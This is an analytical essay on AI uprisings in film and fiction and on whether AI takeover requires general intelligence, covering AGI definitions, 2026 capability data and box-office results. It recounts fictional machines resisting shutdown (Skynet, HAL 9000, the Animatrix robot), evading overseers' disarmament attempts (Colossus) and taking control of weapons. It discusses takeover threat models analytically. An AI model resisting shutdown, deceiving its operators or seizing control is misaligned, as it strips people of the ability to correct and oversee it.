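# AI uprisings in film, video and commentary, and the assumption that they require general intelligence

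## What an AI uprising is and what general intelligence means

An AI uprising is a fictional event in which machines openly revolt against the people who made them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise against their makers and kill nearly all humans. The best-known film version is probably *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. When someone mentions such a scene in a discussion of real technology, a likely reply is that it cannot happen because today's AI is narrow.

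That answer depends on a distinction between narrow and general machines, and on the belief that only general ones could do harm on such a scale. Both the distinction and the belief are less clear than they sound. People can also easily confuse different properties of a machine, such as how many things it can do, whether it pursues goals and whether it feels anything.

### The terms

Narrow AI can do one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and could do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a clear fictional example because it runs the spacecraft, plays chess, reads lips and comments on a crewman's sketches. Superintelligence is a system far better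 than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, like the operating systems in the film *Her* (2013), which outgrow human company within months. How many tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Deep Blue was better than any person at chess, and a system could cover every subject at the level of a mediocre student.

Agency means pursuing goals over many steps by planning and acting. A self-driving car has some agency because it drives to an address and finds another route when a road is closed, although its intelligence is narrow. A language model that answers one question and then stops has almost none, even if it can discuss many subjects.

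Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences, which the definition of AGI does not mention. In fiction, consciousness usually appears as self-awareness, and the trouble starts when a machine becomes conscious of itself. Most people believe that dogs are conscious, but nobody thinks a dog could do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. It is also at least conceivable that a machine could do everything a good lawyer or engineer does without experiencing anything.

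An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. An uprising is the openly violent form shown in fiction. Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes a nonviolent takeover, in which the machines that plan the world's economy arrange for their opponents to lose their posts. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some existential risks, such as a large asteroid, don't involve machines. A permanent AI takeover would normally count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A malfunction that killed ten million people would be terrible but not existential, since humanity would survive and remain in charge.

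Uprising films tend to give their machines all of these properties in the same scene, which may be why audiences readily treat them as one.

### Where the term "AGI" came from, and why its definitions disagree

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud applied the phrase to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take a person's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military work. Examples in the paper include running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. Gubrud adds that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious".

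Gubrud's paper, which contains the first known use of the term AGI, mentions the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control, but it mostly discusses the danger from machines that obey. Human workers and soldiers get tired, make mistakes and balk at pointless wars, and Gubrud argues that this has always limited how fast a country could arm and fight. A fully automated war machine would remove that limit, and rival states that owned such machines would have strong reasons to strike first.

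The phrase did not catch on then, but a different group arrived at it independently several years later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term became popular among researchers who thought their colleagues were concentrating too much on single tasks, with Deep Blue as the main example. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was one of those who wanted a new name. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI". That seemed too provocative, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The existing term "strong AI" had the drawbacks that it implied systems like Deep Blue were weak and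 that philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really does have one.

Goertzel never thought the new name was exact. He concedes that no real system will be totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined, so much so that Legg and a colleague collected more than seventy definitions of it. Later writers have mostly made these two complaints more precise. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that researchers define AGI loosely, by contrast with narrow AI, and that companies sometimes announce progress towards it based on plainly narrow systems. Their example is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind called a milestone on the way to AGI, although logical inference programs dating back to the 1950s could already prove the theorems of Euclidean geometry.

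People disagree about what general intelligence means partly because a definition has to settle both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria researchers use, contrasts two well-known schemes. Morris and colleagues grade systems by how well they perform compared with people, but class their breadth only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue instead that generality is a matter of degree, and propose five levels of it. Under the older scheme, a system in the middle of their scale has to be classed as either narrow or general.

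Defining general intelligence by comparison with human ability has its own problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" doesn't specify which tasks count, how to combine different abilities into one score, or how much time or computing power to allow when comparing machines with people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even human intelligence is not truly general, partly because of a mathematical result that no single learning method works best on every problem. This second objection seems weaker, because defining AGI as doing *most* intellectual tasks about as well as people doesn't require it to do well on every possible problem. The objection about combining abilities is harder to answer, because a machine may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the definition doesn't specify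 how to weigh these against each other.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI exists or is near to people using different definitions without saying so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) doubts that more evidence would help. In 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, both sides of the debate largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. On this view, "general intelligence" is like "art" or "democracy", terms that both describe and praise, and that competent speakers keep disputing even when they know all the facts.

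### How general AI is in late 2026

The leading public models now work across most intellectual fields, from mathematics and science to programming, and can carry out long tasks as agents, but their abilities remain uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a gold-medal performance at the world finals of university programming and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. It then tests 18 models on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly four times each, and on that measure the same five average 85.8%. Visual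 perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, though nobody asked them for sixteen correct answers in a row. More importantly, people and models had trouble with different tasks. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of visual perception, found accuracy at counting between 4.6% and 27.5%, even as overall scores rose.

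AI agents show the same pattern on longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's coding agents speed up its research and where their performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks its researchers give the agents. The agents do worse on research with no fixed goal, which AI as Normal Technology's *AI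 agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* treats as an unresolved bottleneck.

A model that drafts contracts, proves theorems and repairs software does far more than a small family of tasks, so it is certainly not narrow in the sense that Deep Blue was. The premise of the common remark, that today's AI is narrow, is therefore out of date on any ordinary reading. It does not follow that AGI has arrived. Critics who accept every number above can still disagree about that, since those who average over tasks will be inclined to say that it has and those who look at the worst results will say that it has not.

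In a 2026 comment in the journal *Nature*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus replies for himself and two colleagues that such claims mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility, which was always the point of the term. The dispute is partly about the meaning of a word and partly factual, since people can find out how well a model copes with situations unlike its tests.

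In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) predicted something close to this, a messy series of small improvements that would gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. Without a sharp line, people who wait until AI is general can't tell when to start worrying. It is slower to ask which abilities a particular harm would require and whether existing systems have them, but those questions can at least be answered.

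### The depiction claim, the necessity claim and the dismissal

Discussions of AI uprisings mix three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The depiction claim is that uprising stories show machines with general intelligence. Anyone can check it by watching the films. The necessity claim is that a real takeover, or mass killing by machines, would require general intelligence. Films are not evidence for or against this, because it concerns what a machine would need to do in the real world, where people resist and equipment breaks. The dismissal is that there is no danger to worry about because AGI does not exist or is far off. It depends on both the necessity claim and a judgement about the state of technology.

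The depiction claim can be true while the necessity claim and the dismissal are false. Suppose that every uprising film ever made features a machine with a mind as broad as a person's. Suppose also that a country connects its missile-warning software directly to its launchers to save time. The software sorts radar and satellite signals into attacks and false alarms. It can do nothing else, and it has no views about people. It then misclassifies a signal, the missiles launch, and millions of people die. The depiction claim is true in this case because every film shows a machine with general intelligence. The necessity claim is false because a machine without general intelligence has killed on a vast scale. The dismissal, that there is nothing to fear until AGI arrives, is false for the same reason.

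A person could reasonably reject the necessity claim for killing but accept it for takeover. Software that fires missiles by mistake has not taken control of anything. Holding power over an unwilling population for decades looks like a far more varied job than launching missiles once, and it may well need something close to general intelligence. To justify dismissing the possibility of an AI uprising, that person would still need a reason to think that AGI is a long way off, and the evidence from 2026 makes such a reason harder to find than it was when Deep Blue was the state of the art.

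## How an uprising plot runs, step by step

Most uprising stories follow the same outline. People build a machine to serve or defend them and put it in charge of their labour, weapons or communications. Then something turns it against them, such as an awakening, an order it takes literally or an attempt to switch it off. The machine attacks, and humans win or lose. Writers differ most over the machine's motive. Some machines resent being slaves, others are trying not to be switched off, and a surprising number are still doing what their makers told them.

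### Skynet, the standard case

*The Terminator* (1984) has become the standard version, although it never shows the uprising. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, describes it to Sarah Connor, a waitress whose future son will lead the human resistance. Reese explains that the military connected a defence network to everything and trusted it to run everything. The network became intelligent and decided that all people were a threat, including the ones it was supposed to defend. The machines later sent a cyborg back in time to kill Sarah before she could have her son, and most of the film follows her escape. She crushes the cyborg in a factory press, but nuclear war is still to come.

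In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a second, reprogrammed Terminator arrives from the future and fills in the missing steps. Engineers at Cyberdyne, a computer company, design a new kind of processor from the wreckage of the first cyborg. The US military puts Cyberdyne computers in its stealth bombers, which then fly perfectly without crews, and later gives Skynet control of the country's strategic defence. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997 and becomes self-aware on August 29. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires American missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back and kill its opponents at home. Three billion people die. With the Terminator's help, Sarah and her son John destroy Cyberdyne's research before any of this happens, and the film ends with the war apparently prevented.

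The two films give Skynet slightly different motives. In Reese's account, Skynet decides that humans are dangerous, while in the sequel it reacts to an attempt to shut it down. Neither account mentions hatred, and Reese warns Sarah that the cyborg feels no pity, remorse or fear.

### Butler's takeover without a revolt

The idea that machines might replace humanity as the dominant power on Earth predates the plot in which they fight for it. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he had obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in the colony. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He argues that machines evolve through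 their usefulness to people, as animals do through natural selection, and that people keep making them better at regulating themselves. He expects this self-regulation eventually to be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race", and humans to be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

The machines in Butler's letter have no jealousy, greed or ambition. He expects them to treat people kindly, since they will need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. Humans gradually lose their dominance as more of them spend their lives tending machinery. The letter's only call to violence is addressed to humans, whom Butler urges to destroy every machine at once. If that is no longer possible, he adds, human servitude has already begun. He also looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines", so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it.

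Butler recalls in the preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that he enlarged the letter in 1865 for a paper called the Reasoner. It then grew into three chapters of the novel. The narrator of *Erewhon* reaches a hidden country where the authorities confiscate his watch and keep broken engines in a museum. He learns the reason from a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". Its author argues that someone looking at the young Earth, a hot ball without plants or animals, would have thought it impossible for anything conscious to develop there. He says people who are sure that machines can never become conscious may be making the same mistake. Even if the danger is twenty million years away, he thinks it safer to forbid further progress now. The treatise convinced the Erewhonians, who destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years before the machines had done anything to them.

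### Giving the machine control

Later writers kept Butler's worry about dependence but had someone decide to hand over control, usually for sensible reasons. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, is the most careful example. In the film, Charles Forbin designs a computer to control all of America's nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. The president announces that peace is now secure because the machine can't act out of fear or anger.

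Within minutes Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, called Guardian. The two computers ask for a connection, and soon exchange messages in a language their designers can't understand. When the governments cut the line, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the connection in time for Colossus to intercept one missile, but the other destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town. The engineers then secretly try to disarm the missiles during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, waits, and detonates two warheads in their silos. It offers humanity a choice between prosperity under its rule and "the peace of unburied death". Forbin can't get to the machine because it was sealed to protect it from enemies.

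Other stories differ mainly in what the machine controls. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), it is again defence. Den of Geek's *Ultron and the meaning of robots and AI in modern sci-fi movies* describes the villain as a global defence program that turns against humanity. Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) leaves out the decision. Satellites link the world's telephone exchanges until the network has enough connections to become conscious, and the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground by the time engineers agree to shut them down.

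The Entity, the villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, begins as a cyberweapon and gets its power by breaking into systems that people already depend on. At the start of *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), it shows the crew of a Russian submarine an enemy vessel that isn't there, and the crew's own torpedo sinks their submarine. The Entity then spreads through banking, defence and intelligence networks. Officials can no longer trust anything on a screen, so they have rooms full of typists copy their archives onto paper. Governments compete to capture the Entity because whoever controls it could control the truth. In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), it takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time, planning to launch them and survive in a protected digital vault. The agent Ethan Hunt recovers its original source code from the sunken submarine, and his team uses the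 code to trap the Entity in a storage device.

### Resentment, self-defence and literal obedience

An awakening explains why the story starts on a particular day, but the writer still has to give the machine a reason to turn hostile. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer wakes up after its owners have added more and more jobs and processors, much as Clarke's telephone network does. It becomes best friends with its technician and helps the Moon's prisoners win their freedom.

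The oldest of these reasons, resentment of servitude, appears in Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920). The robots are living workers made from artificial tissue. Harry Domin, who manages the island factory that produces them, expects them to make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work again. Helena Glory comes to campaign for their rights and marries Domin. Years later, governments are using robots as soldiers, and people, with nothing left to do, have stopped having children. At Helena's request, Dr. Gall, one of the factory's scientists, has made some robots more like humans. One of these, Radius, refuses to work and says he wants to be a master over others.

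The robots then organize and issue a proclamation that calls man a parasite and orders the death of every human. It ends, "Then return to work. Work must not be stopped." They surround the factory and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do. But Helena has burned the only instructions for making robots, and Alquist can't rediscover them. The robots seem likely to die out until two of them fall in love, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

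Čapek's characters disagree about the cause of the revolt. Gall blames his own alterations to the robots. Busman, the commercial director, points out that Gall changed only a few hundred robots among millions. He blames the total number of robots, which grew because the company kept filling orders from all over the world. Either way, the robots have a reason to revolt only if they object to being owned.

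A machine can defend itself without resenting its operators. In *Terminator 2* Skynet attacks when people try to switch it off, and HAL 9000 kills most of its crew for a similar reason. A machine could do the same simply because it had a task it couldn't finish while switched off.

*The Matrix* (1999) leaves the machines' motive uncertain. The programmer Neo discovers that his world is a simulation and that his body lies in a pod where machines draw energy from it. Morpheus, the rebel leader who frees him, says that humans created an artificial intelligence that produced a race of machines, and that a war followed. Nobody remembers which side struck first, but the rebels know that humans darkened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. By Morpheus's account, the machines responded by imprisoning humans and using their bodies for energy.

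A companion film, *The Animatrix* (2003), makes self-defence explicit and combines it with the older motive of resentment. A household robot kills its owner, who was about to have it scrapped, and testifies at its trial that it did not want to die. Governments order the destruction of its whole model line. The surviving robots set up their own country and apply to join the United Nations, and the human states respond by bombing them. By the end the machines have many reasons for resentment, but the first killing required only a wish to survive.

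A plot based on literal obedience needs even less. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is probably the purest example. Underhill sells household robots in a small American town until a competitor arrives with humanoids that offer their services for free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They stop people from driving, cooking or taking up any hobby that might cause an injury, and they give drugs or a brain operation to anyone who remains unhappy.

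Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids after a terrible war. He made their central computer impossible to tamper with because he feared people would turn his invention into a weapon. Sledge tries to destroy the computer from a distance and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill quickly assures the humanoid that he is very happy, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. The machines do exactly what Sledge ordered and never rebel, but his order did not allow people to refuse.

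In *I, Robot* (2004) the obedience is less exact. The film takes its title and the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, and earlier laws override later ones. The detective Del Spooner investigates the death of a robot designer just as the designer's company is sending a new model into millions of homes. He finds that VIKI, the company's central computer, has concluded that wars and pollution make people a danger to themselves. VIKI uses the new robots to impose a curfew and accepts that some humans will have to die for the safety of the rest. Spooner and Sonny, a robot who can disregard the laws, inject VIKI's brain with microscopic machines that destroy it.

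VIKI's reasoning is looser than that of Williamson's humanoids, though they are often grouped together. The First Law protects each human being, but VIKI replaces it with the protection of humanity in general, which permits killing some people. Colossus falls in between. Its designers wanted it to prevent war, and it does, but nobody asked it to govern. All three machines could sincerely say they were doing their jobs.

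The Entity is harder to classify, because the films give it little motive beyond its own survival. Final Draft's *'M3GAN 2.0' and 10 Movies That Show Tech Gone Wild* introduces it by asking what villain could be "malicious enough" to face Tom Cruise. Viewers seem to expect malice of a villain and to supply it themselves.

### Means of attack

The machines usually attack with whatever they already control. Čapek's robots have rifles because governments made them soldiers, and Skynet has missiles because it ran missile defence. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, summarizes the opening of *The Creator* (2023) as humanoid robots growing powerful enough to detonate a nuclear weapon in Los Angeles. Later in the film, however, a character says that a human coding error caused the explosion and that the authorities blamed the robots.

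In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which opened in American cinemas in February 2026, an AI wins mainly by keeping people occupied. A man walks into a Los Angeles diner and says he comes from a future in which a superintelligence has destroyed humanity. He says some combination of the customers can prevent this, and he is on his 117th attempt to find it. He wants to install safety protocols in one particular AI before it becomes sentient, while a nine-year-old boy in a nearby house is still writing its code. He considers the invention of AI inevitable and doesn't try to stop it.

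The recruits have already experienced early versions of the disaster. Two are teachers whose pupils move like sleepwalkers, controlled by their phones. Another, Susan, lost her son in a school shooting and paid for a clone of him that recites advertisements. A fourth, Ingrid, is allergic to electronics, and her boyfriend has left her for a permanent life in virtual reality. On the way to the house they face hired gunmen, a mob of teenagers and a giant centaur made of kittens. Ingrid installs the protocols and the group celebrates, but then she realizes that the AI has tricked them. The man goes back to the diner to begin attempt 118. He now plans to use rats to give the whole world Ingrid's allergy.

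BFI's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* describes the film as a satire on the claim that everyone will inevitably use generative AI. That fits the plot, in which most of humanity's defeat happens before the AI exists, through products people chose to buy. In 1863, Butler described something similar with steam engines.

### Endings

Humans win in about four out of five films that contain a serious AI threat, based on a hobby dataset compiled by the science fiction author Jason Boyd. *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* now lists 157 films about AI, although parts of the text still mention an earlier total of 61. The characters avert the threat in 81 of the films, the machines win irreversibly in 20, and the other 56 contain no threat of that kind.

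The count depends on which films one website chose to include and how it classified them. Boyd classes *The Terminator* as a threat averted, although it ends with a nuclear war on the way, and he defines a category for ongoing threats but lists no films under it. Both choices make humans look more successful than they are in the films. The figure of four in five is a rough illustration and probably somewhat too high.

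Senses of Cinema, an online film journal, argues that dystopian endings now often replace the traditional happy one, citing two films from 2017. In *Alien: Covenant* an android defeats the last human who opposes it, but *Logan*, in which an ageing mutant hero dies, isn't about AI. Two films can't establish a trend, and bleak endings in this genre date back at least to 1970, when *Colossus* ended with the machine in charge.

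A human victory nearly always depends on finding one vulnerable place. Sarah Connor's allies destroy a processor and the files about it, Spooner reaches VIKI's brain, and Hunt recovers a single copy of the source code. In *Colossus* and "With Folded Hands", the inventors have already made the vital part inaccessible, and humans lose. A sequel can also undo the victory. In *Terminator 3* (2003), destroying Cyberdyne's work has only postponed the war, because by then Skynet is software running on computers all over the world, with no central machine to destroy.

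### Why writers keep to this form

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives one explanation in *Existential Risks* (2002), an early survey of threats to human survival. He asks when the reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such an event may be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes defeat, but it would be no fun to watch, so few people make films about it. If people judge what is realistic partly by what they have seen and read, they will overestimate the dangers that make good stories and neglect the rest. Bostrom calls this "good-story bias" and recommends giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

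Bostrom supposes that films shape these judgements but offers no evidence that they do, and he describes research on how people perceive risk as "rather messy". People also tend to apply his advice to only half of the plot. He doubts a scenario in which robots attack *and* heroes repel them, so someone who distrusts the war because it makes a good story should distrust the victory for the same reason. He thinks this correction might even raise the total probability of existential catastrophe, since it would give more weight to dangers that nobody has dramatized. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* later developed this thought by describing a kind of catastrophe that would be very hard to turn into a film. It argues that catastrophe may come from many social and natural processes acting together, several of which would look unimportant if studied separately.

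Films also need an enemy that the audience can see. Skynet is a computer network, but as Boyd points out, people remember a machine with Arnold Schwarzenegger's face. The Entity works through a human agent named Gabriel, whom Hunt can fight on the roof of a train. VIKI appears as a woman's face in a cube of light, and the AI in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* takes the form of a boy. The novelist John Scalzi traces these choices to the time before computers, when writers had no real thinking machines to copy and so borrowed from older monsters. He sees the Terminator as a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, which can't depart from the mission inscribed in it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, told Empire in 2023 that films about AI get it wrong because they are made "by humans, for humans".

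The need for a satisfying ending also limits what the machine can do. An enemy that can end the world raises the stakes, but the heroes have nothing to do if it can't lose. Boyd thinks this is why the machine so often nearly wins and then turns out to have an off switch, and notes that killing everyone makes sequels difficult. This pressure seems greatest in expensive films. Čapek and Williamson, writing for the stage and for a magazine, let their machines defeat humanity. *Terminator 3* shows that a big studio film can also let the machines win, though it could build on two earlier films in which the heroes escaped.

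### The box office in 2025 and 2026

Several films with machine villains did badly in these two years. Disney's *Tron: Ares* (October 2025) is about computer programs that a company brings into the real world as soldiers. One breaks with his owner, and another carries out orders far too literally. The film opened at the top of the American chart, but according to The Numbers, a box-office database, its takings fell 67% in the second weekend, and it finished with $142.2 million worldwide. The Numbers lists a production budget of $180 million, while Landrum (2025), reporting the opening weekend for the Associated Press, put it at $150 million. Laughing Place, a Disney news site, relayed a later Deadline estimate that the film had cost $220 million and would lose $132.7 million after counting marketing and all other income.

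*M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, made roughly $180 million in 2023. Its sequel, *M3GAN 2.0* (June 2025), took about $39 million worldwide, with three times the original's $12 million budget. KQED notes that the sequel borrows from *Terminator 2* by turning the first film's killer into a protector against a more advanced robot. *Mercy*, in which an AI judge tries a detective for murder, led the American chart in late January 2026 with only $10.8 million. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* earned $9.7 million on a $20 million budget.

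Each film had problems besides any audience fatigue with AI. Looper's *Why Tron: Ares Bombed At The Box Office* blames the choice of Jared Leto as the star and a series that was never very popular. The original *Tron* earned $33 million in North America in 1982 and was only the 22nd biggest film of that year. TheWrap's *After Limp 'Ares' Box Office Opening, 'Tron' Remains in Franchise Limbo* reports that Disney had already abandoned one attempt at a third film in 2015. Only 57% of the 245 reviews of *M3GAN 2.0* on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable, but 81% of the viewers who rated it liked it, so those who bought tickets were not obviously tired of the subject.

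*The Final Reckoning* is also evidence against the idea that audiences are simply tired of AI villains. It had one and took roughly $600 million in 2025, although it cost so much to make that it may not have earned a profit. Most of its audience presumably came for Tom Cruise and his stunts. The five films all differ in budget, star and reputation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the villain.

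Two surprise hits of 2026 were horror films with no rogue computer. Fortune (2026) reports that *Obsession*, which cost $750,000, has made more than $300 million worldwide, and that *Backrooms*, based on an internet legend about endless empty rooms, has made more than $270 million. *Do filmmakers have nightmares about generative AI?* interprets both as indirect stories about AI, and compares a character in *Backrooms* who loses touch with reality to people who develop delusions while talking to chatbots. The comparison is loose, and many viewers will not have thought of it. If this interpretation is right, audiences in 2026 were still willing to pay for stories about their fear of AI but avoided the familiar uprising plot.

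## What fictional machines need to be able to do

In a few lines of dialogue, Skynet becomes self-aware, decides that people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Self-awareness, wanting to stay switched on and knowing how to provoke Russia are different things, and a machine could have one without the others, although the dialogue can make them sound like a single change in which a machine becomes intelligent. Only some of them are relevant to the depiction claim, which is that uprising stories show machines with general intelligence.

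### Six traits that stories combine

General intelligence, by definition, includes competence at many kinds of task. Films usually establish this breadth through conversation, because a machine that talks sensibly about any subject seems capable of anything, and conversation is more entertaining to watch than routine work.

Long-range planning means choosing actions now to get results much later. An AGI would have to do this reasonably well, because running a business or a military campaign is an intellectual task that requires it. But planning doesn't require general intelligence, since Deep Blue, which could only play chess, searched many moves ahead.

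Understanding people means predicting what they believe, want and will do. Teaching, negotiating and practising law depend on it, so AGI would need a good deal of it too. A narrow system can have a small part of this ability. For example, an advertising program can predict which link someone will click without representing anything else about them.

The definition of general intelligence does not include self-awareness, a wish to survive or hostility. Evolution gave animals a wish to survive, but being good at intellectual tasks does not obviously produce one. Writers often have machines become hostile, meaning that they want to harm people, when they become self-aware, without explaining the connection. Business Insider's *Here's What 'Terminator' Gets Wrong About AI* summarises the plot by saying that Skynet goes from coordinating national defence to coordinating the destruction of humanity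 "for some reason".

One likely reason the six traits appear together is that writers are copying people, who have all of them. *Fiction meets fact*, which compares recent films and series with real technology, observes that these works often give robots human-like emotions and intentions. Čapek was open about this. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of *R.U.R.* in London, he complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots, and said he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots".

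### Five machines compared

HAL 9000 and the computer in *WarGames* are useful comparisons with Skynet because both endanger people without declaring any hatred of them. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault in an antenna component, but the astronauts David Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with it. They discuss disconnecting HAL inside a pod, where they think it can't hear them, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It then uses a pod to kill Poole while he is working outside, cuts off life support to three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one by one.

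The film leaves HAL's motive uncertain. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, explains that HAL had orders to report information accurately and to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. Killing the crew would resolve the conflict between these orders, because HAL would no longer have anyone to deceive.

*WarGames* (1983) begins with a drill in which many American missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers replace them with WOPR, a military computer that constantly plays out possible wars. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for unreleased computer games, dials into it by accident and starts a game of Global Thermonuclear War as the Soviet Union. WOPR keeps playing after he disconnects, and its simulated attacks appear on screens at air defence headquarters, where officers prepare to retaliate.

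Lightman and Stephen Falken, the computer's designer, persuade the commanders to wait for confirmation of a real explosion, which never comes. WOPR then tries to launch the missiles itself by guessing the codes. The officers can't unplug it, because the silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of the headquarters and fire. Falken and Lightman get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then plays out every nuclear strategy it knows, concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", and offers Falken a game of chess.

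The scores below are judgements based on what each machine does in its story. Skynet's scores are based on the first two *Terminator* films, and Colossus's are based on the 1970 film.

| Trait | Skynet | Colossus | HAL 9000 | *WarGames* computer | Robots in *R.U.R.* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of competence | High: runs defence, then makes cyborgs and uses time travel | High: does new mathematics, builds itself a voice, designs a larger computer complex | High: runs the ship, plays chess, discusses drawings | Low: plays games, including simulated wars | High: do factory, domestic and military work |
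| Long-range planning | High: provokes a Russian counterattack; tries to prevent an enemy's birth | High: lets a secret disarmament plan proceed before punishing it | Some: attacks when one astronaut is outside | Some, within a game: plans strikes and searches for codes | Some: organize a worldwide revolt, but kill the people who could make more robots |
| Understanding of people | Some: predicts retaliation; makes cyborgs that pass as human | Some: uses threats well, but a pretended love affair fools it | High: reads lips, asks Bowman about his doubts | Very little: can't tell a game from a real war | Some: cite human history as their lesson in killing and ruling |
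| Self-awareness | Yes: begins on a stated date | Unclear: calls itself "I", but has no awakening scene | Claimed: calls itself conscious; Bowman can't say if its feelings are real | None shown | Some robots, after Dr. Gall's changes |
| Wish to survive | Yes: attacks when operators try to switch it off | Perhaps only to continue its mission | Yes, though it also cites the mission | None shown | None at first: one says it doesn't fear death. Survivors later beg for a way to continue |
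| Hostility | Partial: treats everyone as a threat | No: expects people to love it eventually | No: stays polite | No | Yes: orders the death of every human |

Four of the five machines have broad abilities, so the depiction claim fits them fairly well. Čapek's robots fit it slightly less neatly. Domin, the factory manager in Čapek's play, wants workers with everything unnecessary left out, and says a working machine must not play the piano or feel happy. He tells Helena that robots have excellent memories but never think of anything new. They can replace people in nearly every job, so their abilities are broad, but a definition of general intelligence that required originality would exclude most of them.

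The *WarGames* computer is the exception. It can hold a simple conversation, but it is good at only one family of tasks. For most of the film, it is dangerous partly because it understands so little. It comes closest to general intelligence in the last scene, when it saves everybody by applying a lesson from noughts and crosses to nuclear war.

Of the machines in these stories, only the robots in *R.U.R.* are plainly hostile. People who remember the others as evil have probably imagined the malice or inferred it from the music and red lights.

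### Which traits the plots could lose

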